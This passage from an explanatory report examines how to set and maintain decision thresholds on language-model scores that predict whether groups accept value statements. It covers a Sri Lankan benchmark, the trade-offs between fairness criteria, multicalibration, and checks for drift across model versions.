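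With a random order, the threshold for B is close to 0.5, but the two thresholds for A still differ. They differ because exactly one statement is right in 140 of the 203 questions, so rejecting one makes the other more likely to be right. A rule could use this without knowing the order, for example by setting a low threshold for the higher-scoring statement and a high one for the other. Such a rule would be a fairer comparison for the fitted rule than a threshold of 0.5, but it would still exploit the way the questions were written and wouldn't work for statements presented alone.

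Single statements are more common in practice. Someone who wants to know whether Sri Lankans would accept one Sinhala statement about divorce has no A or B, so they cannot choose between the thresholds 0.92, 0.16 and 0.50. They need a threshold fitted to single statements, with the order removed.

### How well the gain is supported

If both accuracies refer to the 797 evaluation questions, the thresholds raised the number of correct answers from 709 to 730. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke don't plainly state which questions they scored the threshold settings on. They describe a cross-validated search on the labelled questions, but an accuracy of 0.890 is impossible with 203 questions, because 180 correct answers give 0.887 and 181 give 0.892. The three earlier accuracies in the table of versions are also impossible with 203 questions, but all five accuracies are possible with 797, so the figures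 appear to come from the evaluation questions.

The researchers used all the labelled data for training and kept no separate validation set. If they compared the final settings on the evaluation questions and kept the best, the reported accuracy is too high, though probably only slightly. In the version of the paper with the detailed comparison, all five fitted settings scored between 0.910 and 0.9134, so even the worst answered about 16 more questions correctly than the default. That version reports an accuracy of 0.9134 for the chosen thresholds in its table and 0.916 in its abstract, a difference of two questions.

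Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A net improvement of 21 replies would be within the usual margin of error only if the thresholds had changed at least about 115 replies, for example by correcting 68 and making 47 wrong. The paper does not report how many replies changed, but that many would be surprising because few scores were in the middle range.

Some of the 85 extra training questions may resemble evaluation questions or even share their source. The extra questions came from SinhalaMMLU, a collection of Sri Lankan exam questions that also supplied 491 of the competition's 1,000 items, and both selections drew on civics and health. Any overlap would inflate accuracy both before and after the thresholds were applied, so it wouldn't explain the gain, but the possibility makes 0.916 harder to interpret.

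The researchers list answer-position bias among the remaining challenges. They compared five models but fitted thresholds only for the one they chose, Llama 3.1. They don't report swapping the two statements or where they placed in the final ranking. Other entries could show whether the benefit extends to other systems, particularly if their teams used a threshold of 0.5 or ignored the order of the statements. The organisers planned to announce the ranking on 1 August 2026. In the second call for papers, PlurVA-LLM (2026) set the workshop for 10 November and promised to publish accepted archival papers in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-technology research.

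### What the labels represent

Even a threshold unaffected by the order would be only as meaningful as the labels it is based on. The Sri Lankan questions come from LKValues, a project by Muthugala and colleagues. Its survey determined which values the questions cover but, as with the tolerance item, not which answers are right.

The team put 41 questions online for 30 days in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They had hoped for 385 respondents but got 205 volunteers, of whom 162 were Sinhalese and 3 were Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. Of 51 candidate values, 40 had the support of more than half the respondents, and these became the dataset's categories.

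Some of the survey results probably reflect the questions more than the people. Only 8% of respondents endorsed "anti-corruption" and 11% "democracy", and Muthugala and colleagues caution against reading such figures as a measure of how important the values are to society. The list of categories also wasn't applied strictly, since one published example question is labelled "peace", which had only 32% support in the survey.

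The team then produced the 1,000 items. A language model picked out 1,600 SinhalaMMLU questions that seemed to involve one of the values, and the researchers selected 491 by hand. They rewrote each as a question with two statements, editing the statements so that one, both or neither would be right. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated the other 509 items from these examples, under human supervision. Finally, students from the Sinhalese, Tamil, Muslim and Burgher communities checked the items.

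Annotators were told to judge which statements were justifiable under Sri Lankan norms and, when unsure, to follow typical social expectations rather than personal preference. The labels therefore record the socially expected answer, which can differ from the one most people would give for themselves.

One published example, filed under patriotism, is a question about how best to make students appreciate their school's service to the nation. Statement A is that singing the school anthem is a way to build loyalty, and statement B is that teaching the subject matter is more important than the anthem. The correct answer is B alone, so a system that also accepts A makes an error. Many Sri Lankans might well find A acceptable, but nobody surveyed a sample of them, so the label is closer to a civics exam answer than to a measure of public opinion.

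The labels also seem to depend little on specifically Sri Lankan norms. Muthugala and colleagues gave each model one prompt that referred to Sri Lankan customs and another that referred to universal human values. For the four most accurate models, the Sri Lankan prompt changed accuracy on the Sinhala questions by between −1.3 and +3.3 percentage points. The most accurate, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.955 accuracy in Sinhala across the two prompts, without any training on the dataset or any fitted threshold. The researchers say the benchmark tests widely recognised values in a Sri Lankan setting, not values unique to the country.

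The labels also can't support separate thresholds for communities within Sri Lanka. Each item has one answer for the whole country, even though support for spirituality, for example, varied widely between ethnic groups in the survey. The two teams' prompts describe different populations. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke's refers to the values of all four communities, while the Sri Lankan prompt used by Muthugala and colleagues specifies Sinhalese Buddhist customs. There are no Tamil-language items, although the survey was available in Tamil.

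Setting a threshold for predicting what Sri Lankans accept would require different data. Researchers could show single Sinhala statements to a broad sample of people, ask whether each is acceptable, and record each respondent's community. A few hundred of the existing statements would be enough for a first comparison with the LKValues labels. Where respondents disagree with the labels, the current thresholds favour predictions that match the labels.

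## One threshold for everyone or one for each group

If researchers record each respondent's community, they can fit a threshold for each community instead of one for the whole country. Separate thresholds usually reduce errors, but the same score can then count as yes in one group and no in another. Most research on whether this is fair concerns decisions about individuals, such as loans and bail, and predictions about a group's values raise only some of the same problems.

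### Two groups, four pairs of cut-offs

In an invented example, group A accepts 30% of a set of statements and group B accepts 60%. The model gives each statement a score, x, on a log-odds-like scale that does not account for these base rates. In both groups, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of +1 for accepted statements and −1 for rejected ones.

With a shared threshold of x = 0, the model predicts yes for 84% of the accepted statements and 16% of the rejected ones in each group, so 16% of its predictions are wrong.

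This cut corresponds to a threshold of 0.50 on scores that assume a base rate of 50%, and it doesn't minimise errors. On those scores, the earlier base-rate adjustment gives thresholds of 0.70 for group A and 0.40 for group B. A score of t lies at x = ½ ln(t/(1 − t)), so the cuts on x are 0.42 for group A and −0.20 for group B.

The table adds two other aims: predicting the correct share of yeses in each group, and predicting the same share in both. Each cell gives group A first, then group B.

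| Aim | Cuts on x | True positive rate | False positive rate | Errors | Predicted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0 / 0 | 84% / 84% | 16% / 16% | 15.9% / 15.9% | 36% / 57% |
| Fewest errors | 0.42 / −0.20 | 72% / 89% | 8% / 21% | 13.9% / 15.4% | 27% / 62% |
| Correct shares | 0.28 / −0.13 | 77% / 87% | 10% / 19% | 14.1% / 15.4% | 30% / 60% |
| Same share in both | −0.34 / 0.47 | 91% / 70% | 25% / 7% | 20.5% / 20.7% | 45% / 45% |

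The actual difference between the groups is 30 points. The predicted difference is 20.5 points with the common threshold and 34.7 with the most accurate thresholds. Anyone comparing two countries by counting predicted yeses should therefore use the thresholds that match each group's actual share of yeses, or average calibrated scores instead. The target in the last row makes no sense for predictions of opinion, because even a perfect model would miss it when the groups really disagree.

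Setting a separate threshold for each group improves accuracy modestly. If the groups are equally large, it lowers the average error from 15.9% to 14.6%, while the best common threshold, 0.10, lowers it to 15.7%.

A single threshold can also produce the same decisions as separate ones. If the model adjusts its scores for each group's base rate, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.39 in group A and 0.69 in group B. A threshold of 0.5 on the adjusted scores then gives the same decisions as raw-score thresholds of 0.70 for group A and 0.40 for group B. The number of thresholds therefore matters less than whether group membership is allowed to affect the decision, through either the score or the threshold.

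### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions that a fair score might have to meet: it is calibrated within each group, people whose true answer is yes have the same average score in both groups, and the same is true of people whose true answer is no. They prove that all three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

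A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the base rate p. Let a be the average score of real yeses and b the average score of real noes, the same in both groups. Then

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b.

For group A this means 1 − a = 2.33b, and for group B it means 1 − a = 0.67b. Both equations can hold at once only if b = 0 and a = 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

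This conflict will usually arise in value predictions, since a difference in base rates is often the reason for studying two groups. It also arises in yes/no decisions. With the common threshold, both groups have the same true and false positive rates, but a predicted yes is right 89% of the time in group B and only 69% of the time in group A.

The data can't show which criterion is appropriate. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) describe two situations with the same kind of distributions as in the example. In the first, the evidence is something like a driving record, which is related to the group only through the outcome. The most accurate score then includes an adjustment for group, which they compare to profiling. In the second, the evidence is something like income, which predicts repayment equally well for everyone but is lower in one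 group. The most accurate score then ignores the group, and equalising the error rates requires an adjustment for group.

The scores, groups and outcomes have identical distributions in both situations, so no test that uses only these can distinguish the two. Doing so requires knowing how the score arose, which is difficult with a language model. For example, when Lyu and colleagues gave models a randomly chosen country, the forecasts still moved towards that country's typical answers.

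### What equal error rates achieve and cost

Hardt and colleagues propose two standards. "Equal opportunity" requires the same true positive rate in every group, and one threshold per group can achieve it. "Equalised odds" also requires the same false positive rate. If the model ranks one group's cases less accurately, a single threshold per group usually can't equalise both rates. The method then uses two thresholds and decides the cases between them partly at random, which makes predictions for the other groups as poor as those for the group the model predicts worst.

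They tested these standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a lender who makes money on borrowers whose chance of not defaulting is at least 82%:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, chosen for profit | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Same share of approvals in every group | 69.8% |

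Separate thresholds added only 0.7% to the lender's profit, so the case for them was weak even on commercial grounds. Requiring equal error rates cost the lender much more, but Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear this cost, because otherwise a minority group suffers when its members are poorly predicted. Under the requirement, the lender loses money until it collects better data.

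That argument also applies to a company that moderates posts in many languages. It is less convincing for a survey researcher, because worsening the predictions for English speakers doesn't help anyone learn what Khmer speakers think.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject equal error rates as a test of fairness. They argue that when groups have different base rates, their error rates will normally differ even if the same well-founded standard applies to everyone. An error rate averages over all cases, including those far from the cut-off, whereas fairness concerns how the rule treats cases close to it.

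The paper's main example uses data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, so the best threshold is a risk of 25%. Equal false positive rates would instead require thresholds of 17% and 31%. The paper assigns 17% to black defendants, but this seems to be a slip. The group with more high-risk members needs the higher threshold to equalize the rates, and the paper later describes the standard for white defendants as too strict, which fits the lower threshold. Either way, defendants with a risk between 17% and 31% would be detained or released depending on their race.

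A low false positive rate can result from bad predictions. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the scores of black defendants, the two groups' false positive rates became equal once the AUROC had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A model that can hardly tell one group's statements apart may therefore pass a test for equal error rates that a better model fails.

Error rates also depend on which statements are tested, so the rates for two countries are comparable only if the statements are comparable. If a model wrongly accepts 16 of the 100 statements that a community rejects, its false positive rate is 16%. Adding 100 statements that almost nobody would accept, all scored low enough for the model to reject, halves the rate to 8% without improving any prediction.

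### Equalising error rates with a closed model

Someone who still wants similar error rates can get them without retraining the model. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) describes a method for commercial models that return token probabilities but whose internal workings are hidden. The method obtains the model's probability for each answer and each group, recalibrates these probabilities on labelled examples, and trains a small classifier on the results to make the decisions. A setting determines how much accuracy to give up for smaller differences between groups.

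The researchers tested four language models, including GPT-4o, on five datasets about income, reoffending, occupation and toxic comments. None of the datasets involved predicting whether people accept a statement. The main tests used between 2,000 and 20,000 labelled training examples. The method generally gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than the unadjusted predictions.

One test on an income dataset used between 100 and 20,000 labels. With fewer than 1,000, the method did better than the same fairness techniques applied to the original data or to the model's internal representations. It uses four numbers per person, compared with 97 for the original data and at least 4,096 for the internal representations, so it is easier to fit on little data. With more labels, the alternatives did better. The method is therefore plausible for value questions with several hundred human answers,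 but it is untested on them.

The toxic comments come closest to a moderation task. The groups were the religions a comment mentioned, and one comment could mention several. Xian and colleagues gave some rare combinations less weight because their error rates were too noisy to measure well. Error rates for a small community within a larger one would also be hard to measure.

### Arguments for separate thresholds

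The simplest argument for separate thresholds is that they reduce error. In the two-group example, a common threshold lowers accuracy for both groups. The loss can be much larger when scores are low in one language, as in the confidence tests of Yao and colleagues. If one large population dominates the pooled data, decisions for speakers of a smaller language depend on a threshold based mostly on how the model scores the larger population's statements.

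A common threshold can also treat groups unequally. Courts in Broward County used the risk tool COMPAS, which scored defendants without regard to sex. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so detaining everyone above a certain score would jail women who were less likely to reoffend than men who went free. They conclude that it is often fairer to include sex in the risk estimate and then apply one standard to everyone. For value predictions, this means calibrating the scores within each group, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of yes in every group, and then using one threshold for all of them.

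### Arguments against them

Separate thresholds require knowing which group a case belongs to. This is easy for a national survey, but a platform may have to guess a user's community. In one of the datasets of Xian and colleagues, a defendant's race could be predicted from the language model's outputs with a balanced accuracy of only 65.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. If guesses were that poor in the two-group example, separate thresholds would give an average error of 16.2%, compared with 15.9% for the common threshold. The guesses would have to be right about 73% of the time for separate thresholds to match the common one. Smaller adjustments that allow for the uncertainty would avoid the loss, but they would also gain little.

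Small samples make separate thresholds unreliable, and shrinking them towards the pooled value only partly solves this. Attempts to narrow gaps between groups can also shift errors from one group to another. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict which American patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction, in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*. Techniques that included adjusting thresholds narrowed some gaps between groups, but they often increased errors for other groups or lowered overall performance. A technique that works in one setting may also be wrong for another, which Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) call the "portability trap" in *BiMi Sheets*.

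A single threshold for a country can also give wrong predictions for most of a minority. Suppose 80% of a country's people belong to a majority of whom 30% accept divorce, and the other 20% belong to a minority of whom 80% accept it. The national share is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. If everyone gets a score of 0.40, the scores are calibrated for the country, but a threshold of 0.5 gives a prediction of "no" for everyone, which is wrong for 80% of the minority. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that judges applicants only by postcode can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people.

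Splitting the country into smaller groups helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues note that social categories such as race and ethnicity are neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive. A person can be young, rural, Tamil and Christian, and each of those groups could have a different threshold.

The most serious objection to separate thresholds is that a group label can outweigh the evidence about an individual case. With the most accurate thresholds in the two-group example, any raw score between 0.40 and 0.70 becomes no in group A and yes in group B. About 15% of the cases in each group fall in that range, so their predictions depend only on their group. If the cases are people, someone who would say yes has a 28% chance of being wrongly predicted to say no in group A, compared with 11% in group B. These errors affect people who disagree with most of their community, and researchers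 studying values may be particularly interested in them.

### Predicting opinions and deciding about people

How much this objection matters depends on how the prediction is used. If a model predicts whether most Jordanians would accept a statement, a separate threshold for Jordan only affects how accurately the prediction describes Jordanians. No individual is better or worse off because of a different threshold, so accuracy is the natural aim.

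In moderation, online forums can have different rules about swearing, and a threshold fitted to each forum applies equally to everyone who posts there. A threshold that depends on the author's religion or nationality would treat people in the same forum unequally, because the same sentence could be removed for one person and kept for another. Group-specific thresholds would create the same problem if predicted values were used to choose job applicants or tenants.

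A choice of thresholds can be illegal. Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018 that American courts strictly examine government decisions that explicitly depend on race or sex. In employment and housing, a practice can also be unlawful if it harms a protected group without justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Courts have sometimes accepted the use of group information that improves accuracy. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk tools that treat men and women differently in sentencing, but did not rule on whether this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

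That account is partly out of date. It cites university admissions as an area where the law allowed some use of race, but in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

In the European Union, statistical accuracy isn't always a defence either. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. EU data protection law also restricts the use of data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions. These restrictions can cover both the group label and the values a model predicts for an identifiable person. The rules vary by country, sector and kind of decision, so any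 threshold that affects individuals needs an up-to-date legal check.

### Recalibrating overlapping groups

Multicalibration avoids having to choose one label per person. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. In an invented example, a model gives everyone in a country a score of 0.60 for accepting a statement. The country has four equally large parts, in which the real shares are:

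| | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 25% | 75% |
| Urban | 45% | 95% |

The overall share is 60%, so the scores look calibrated. The method finds the group and score level with the largest error, based on both the size of the gap and the number of people affected. It replaces the score there with the observed share, then repeats the process until the remaining errors are small. In this example, it first lowers the score of religious people to 0.35 and raises that of secular people to 0.85. Rural and urban people still differ by 20 points within each of these groups, so four more corrections set the score of each of the four subgroups to its true share. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of correct predictions rises from 60% to 75%.

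Ordinary recalibration could not have done this. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that methods that map each score to a new one can't separate cases that share a score but differ in reliability. Multicalibration also uses group membership, so it can separate these cases and improve the ranking of the scores as well as their level.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found the same kind of hidden error in real data, though they were predicting whether a language model's answers were correct. They had already calibrated the predictions by topic. Among answers about computer security with a confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared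 with 90.6% of the rest. Confidence was too high for the first group and too low for the second, and these errors cancelled out within the topic, as opposing errors for two communities can within a country.

Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning reduced the squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. The researchers also show that extra groups help only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss.

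Multicalibration's guarantee is weaker for small communities. In the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use, the permitted squared error in a group is a constant divided by the group's share of the population. With a constant of 0.001, the scores may be off by about 4.5 points for a group that makes up half the population and by about 22 points for one that makes up 2%. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes a related problem, that a small subgroup can contribute little to the overall measure even when its scores are badly wrong. The results should therefore show each community's calibration separately, along with the number of answers it is based on. Multicalibration also needs labelled answers from every group, and the legal limits on using group membership still apply.

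### Calibrating to one person

Another approach is to ask each person a few questions and adjust the predictions to their answers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, tried this with 1,079 Americans, who rated from 0 to 6 how strongly posts from the social network X expressed each of 19 values, such as tradition or humility. Participants were recognising values in a text rather than saying whether they accepted a statement, and the study used no yes/no thresholds.

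Every participant also answered the same 25 calibration questions. To choose them, the researchers had 51 other people rate 30 posts on all 19 values and picked the combinations of post and value that best captured how these people disagreed. A statistical model then combined each participant's 25 answers with the predictions of a language model trained on ratings that people had largely agreed on.

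The researchers measured agreement by the rank correlation between two sets of ratings for the same post, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| A person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on ratings with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The same, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

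The participants all lived in one country and had passed a short training, but they agreed little on which values they saw in the same posts. A national threshold can't represent differences like these. The correlations probably understate the agreement, because most of the 19 ratings for a post were often zero, and small changes then alter the ranking a lot.

The calibration questions improved the correlation by 0.040, less than half of what the extra training had added over agreement with another person. Adjustment helped most for values that people disagreed about, including humility and caring. It helped men and Republicans more than others, which suggests that the shared model had fitted them less well.

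For yes/no predictions, the equivalent would be a personal intercept that raises or lowers all of someone's scores. If the scores are mostly in the middle range, an intercept estimated from 25 answers has a standard error of about 0.45 on the logit scale. A personal threshold estimated at 0.5 could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so it would need shrinking towards the common threshold, as a small group's would.

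Personal calibration suits services with regular users, such as social media feeds, because users can answer questions once and benefit for a long time. It doesn't help predict the opinions of people who haven't answered any questions. It also creates a profile of each person's values. Epstein and colleagues point out that none of their questions are about demographics, but they warn that measuring values in this way could help advertisers tailor persuasion to each person.

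### Giving the score without a yes or no

A yes-or-no prediction is often unnecessary, and the calibrated scores are more informative. In the two-group example, a raw score of 0.60 led to no in group A and yes in group B, which makes the groups look completely opposed. The calibrated scores were 0.39 for group A and 0.69 for group B. If these scores estimate the share of people who accept the statement, each group has a large minority with the opposite view, which a yes or no leaves out wherever the threshold is set.

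Reporting scores without a threshold also lets users set their own or use none. A moderator who considers a wrong yes four times as bad as a wrong no can act on scores of 0.8 or higher, while a researcher can average the same scores to estimate the share of yes answers. If the model reports only yes or no, both depend on a threshold someone else chose, perhaps for another purpose.

Publishing scores as percentages works only if the scores are calibrated for the group in question. A ranking with a well-fitted threshold can give good decisions even when its scores are far too high, but those scores would mislead people if published as percentages. Readers may also treat anything above 50% as a yes, which brings back the default threshold, though including a margin of error helps discourage this.

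Three categories, such as "mostly accepted", "divided" and "mostly rejected", are a reasonable compromise for readers who find percentages hard to use. The limits between them should be the same for every group and apply to calibrated scores. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a statement that 55% of people accept would count as "divided" in every country. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that if the limits differ between groups, each category can still look calibrated while one group faces a lower standard than the other.

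Some uses require a decision, such as whether a platform removes a post or leaves it up. Even then, the score is worth storing with the decision so that someone can apply a different threshold later without rerunning the model.

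## Checking that a fitted threshold still holds

A threshold is fitted to one model, prompt, set of questions and population at one time. Any of these can change while the probabilities still look normal. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a paper on AI systems that analyse studies, treats every edited prompt, swapped model or changed threshold as a new version of the system. A provider's update to a hosted model also creates a new version, even if the model's name stays the same.

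The most useful tool for checking a threshold is an anchor set, a fixed collection of statements with known human answers that someone scores again after each change. Different changes call for different measurements:

| What may have changed | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Old and new scores for the anchor set | The average moves, the order changes, or most statements get the same score |
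| Run of a hosted model | Decisions that change when someone repeats the same requests days later | Clearly more changes than between two runs on one day |
| Question type or topic | Results on a new labelled sample, at the old threshold and at a refitted one | Refitting helps a lot, or the model does no better than the base rate |
| People's opinions | New human answers to old statements | The share of yeses at a given score differs from before |

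### Beating the base rate

A threshold should at least beat a rule that ignores the statement, such as always predicting the more common answer.

In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 typed decision systems, ten of them hosted, on short texts that determine the correct probability. The texts covered 100 bags of tokens, 100 sets of star ratings and 100 summaries of customer chats. One bag holds 12 red, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow tokens, so the chance of drawing red is 60%. Each system answered yes/no questions ("Is the drawn token red?") and multiple-choice questions about the same events. The researchers applied thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and counted a decision as wrong if the correct probability would have led to the opposite one.

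A rule that gave every option the same probability was wrong in 13.9% of decisions. Three of the 13 systems, the hosted model d1 and two open models, did worse than this on both types of question. gpt-6-luna was wrong in 0.1% of its yes/no decisions but 16.5% of its multiple-choice decisions.

Most of the systems that did worse than the rule still ranked the events fairly well. For d1, the rank correlation with the correct probabilities was 0.73 for yes/no questions and 0.88 for multiple choice. After the researchers fitted a temperature on half of the bags, d1 made wrong decisions on the other half 9.2% and 7.4% of the time, respectively. Only one open model, whose answers were almost unrelated to the correct probabilities, remained no better than the rule. The rule was also unusually strong here because the colours were equally common on average. On a second set of bags with unequal colours,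 none of the nine hosted systems tested did worse than the base rate on both question types, though three still did on multiple choice.

### A new model version

Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of Jev on the same bags. The average error of its multiple-choice probabilities fell from 0.210 in version 1.13 to 0.037 in version 1.14, while the error of its yes/no probabilities barely changed, from 0.034 to 0.030.

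A fitted threshold can stop working when a new model version gives more accurate scores. Suppose the old version gives a score of 0.85 to statements with a 60% chance of a yes, and 0.63 to statements with a 40% chance. A fitted threshold of 0.75 correctly separates them. If the new version gives the correct scores of 0.60 and 0.40, the same threshold classifies both groups as no, and 60% of the decisions on the first group are now wrong.

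Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied version changes in models that rate research proposals, a task that involves judgement but not a population's values. Three pairs of open models rated the same proposals, and each pair changed in a different way:

- Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. A new threshold can correct most of a general shift like this.
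- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The average hardly moved, so a check of the average alone would have missed the change.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and no threshold can separate those. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

The second case also shows why the anchor set needs human answers. Gemma 4 separated sound from flawed proposals much better than Gemma 3 did. A threshold chosen to reproduce Gemma 3's decisions would lose some of that improvement, which a threshold fitted to human answers can preserve.

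Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls on 48 anchor items. If more than half of the items get the same score, they advise against using the new model. If the order of the items differs more between versions than between two runs of the same version, they recommend scoring everything again or keeping the old model. If only the level of the scores has moved, and more than 10% of decisions at the cut-off change, recalibration is enough. These limits are conventions they chose after seeing some of the data.

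The check was then applied to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The newer model was stricter, and 12.5% of the decisions on the anchor items changed. On a larger set of proposals, 33% changed, and recalibrating on the anchor items reduced this to 19%. The anchor items revealed the shift but understated its size, so a threshold that passes narrowly is worth testing on a larger set.

If a model returns only a rating or a yes/no answer, a version change can also move the model's internal cut-off. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared the ratings that models gave scientific papers with the percentile at which the same models placed each paper. Claude Opus 4.6 switched from a rating of 2 to a rating of 3 at the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions switched between the 52nd and 58th. Two Gemini models had nearly the same cut-off, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but one placed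 the typical paper at the 75th percentile and the other between the 56th and 57th. Ratings alone can't show whether two models differ in their cut-offs or in where they place the papers. Asking for a probability and applying the threshold outside the model at least keeps the cut-off fixed.

### Another run of the same model

A hosted model can give different scores even if its name stays the same. Zhou and colleagues resent their requests to nine hosted systems after about 11 days. Between 0.2% and 3.1% of the threshold decisions changed for eight of the systems, and 6.5% changed for the ninth, d1-ultra. In the first run, d1-ultra's yes/no answers about the bags were more accurate than its multiple-choice answers. One later run showed no clear difference, and in another the multiple-choice answers were more accurate.

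The two later runs of d1-ultra also differed from each other in 4.2% of decisions, so much of the change may be variation between runs. The study can't separate a change in the model from a change in the software or hardware that runs it. For one Perplexity model, the later requests went to a different company's servers under the same model name, and 2.6% of decisions changed.

It helps to first measure how many decisions change between runs on the same day. Suppose someone scores 200 anchor statements twice in one day and two decisions change. If 13 change two weeks later, chance is an unlikely explanation. If nearly all 13 went from no to yes, the scores have probably risen and the threshold needs refitting. If the changes went in both directions, averaging several runs may help more than a new threshold.

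Sharma and colleagues ran a similar check with 200 items at the start of each session with a hosted model, and never combined results from before and after an alarm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more sensitive check for services that return token probabilities. It compares these probabilities over repeated requests, using statistical tests because they vary somewhat even when nothing has changed. However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities. The method can detect a single step of extra training. A change that small may not affect any yes/no decision, so an alarm is a reason to rescore the anchor set before refitting the threshold.

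### A new topic or type of question

A threshold that works for one question can fail for another, even with the same model on the same day. Sharma and colleagues fitted a yes/no threshold on whether a customer was angry and then used it to detect phishing emails. Jev was as accurate with this threshold as with one fitted on phishing, but the five open models were between 2 and 24 percentage points less accurate.

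Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, found that calibration doesn't necessarily carry over between tasks within one medical specialty. On 172 Spanish exam questions, also given in English, Jev's average confidence was within 1.5 percentage points of its accuracy. On descriptions of patients with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses, its average confidence was 66% but its accuracy was 50%. Of the answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 98.5% were right on the exam and 84.6% on the patient cases.

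The second figure is based on only 13 answers, 11 of them right, so the true share could be from about 58% to 96%. The evidence for overall overconfidence is stronger because it comes from 52 cases. Repeating the requests would not have revealed this overconfidence, since Jev changed its answer in only two of these cases over three runs.

A threshold fitted on statements about family life may also fail on statements about religion or politics. Leaving out one topic at a time, as with countries earlier, gives an estimate of this risk.

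#### Repairs without human answers

Zhou and colleagues tested a way to correct scores without collecting labels. A model might give scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four yes/no questions about the colour of a token, which add up to 1.3. Dividing each score by 1.3 gives 0.54, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08, which can replace the multiple-choice probabilities. On the bags, this reduced the error for 10 of the 13 systems and increased it for none.

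The researchers then tried the same repair on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer is the share of people who chose each option, so this is the part of the study closest to predicting a group's values. The repair made five systems worse, though it had helped all five on the bags. One of them, gpt-6-luna, had given almost perfect yes/no probabilities on the bags, but on the human judgements they were off by 31 points on average, compared with 26 for its multiple-choice probabilities.

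Fitting a temperature on about half of the human judgements worked for all 13 systems and reduced the average error from 0.201 to 0.163. The content-free prompt described earlier also corrects predictions without labels, so it needs to be tested on human answers too, even if it works on examples with known probabilities.

The probabilities a model gives for "acceptable" and "not acceptable" in separate questions should add up to 1, so their sum can still reveal errors. If the model gives 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 0.3 too high, and the two probabilities must be wrong by at least 0.15 on average. A sum of 1 doesn't show that the probabilities are correct, because the model could give 0.9 and 0.1 when the correct values are 0.5 and 0.5.

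### Updating for a new base rate

Sometimes only the mix of statements changes, for example when a new batch contains more statements that the group rejects. The iterative method of Saerens and colleagues can then estimate the new base rate from the scores alone.

Suppose the scores were calibrated on earlier data with a base rate of 50%. A new batch of 200 statements, without human answers, gets these scores:

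| Statements | Original score | Corrected for a rate of 38% | Corrected for a rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 38 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 62 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 74 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Average of all 200 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

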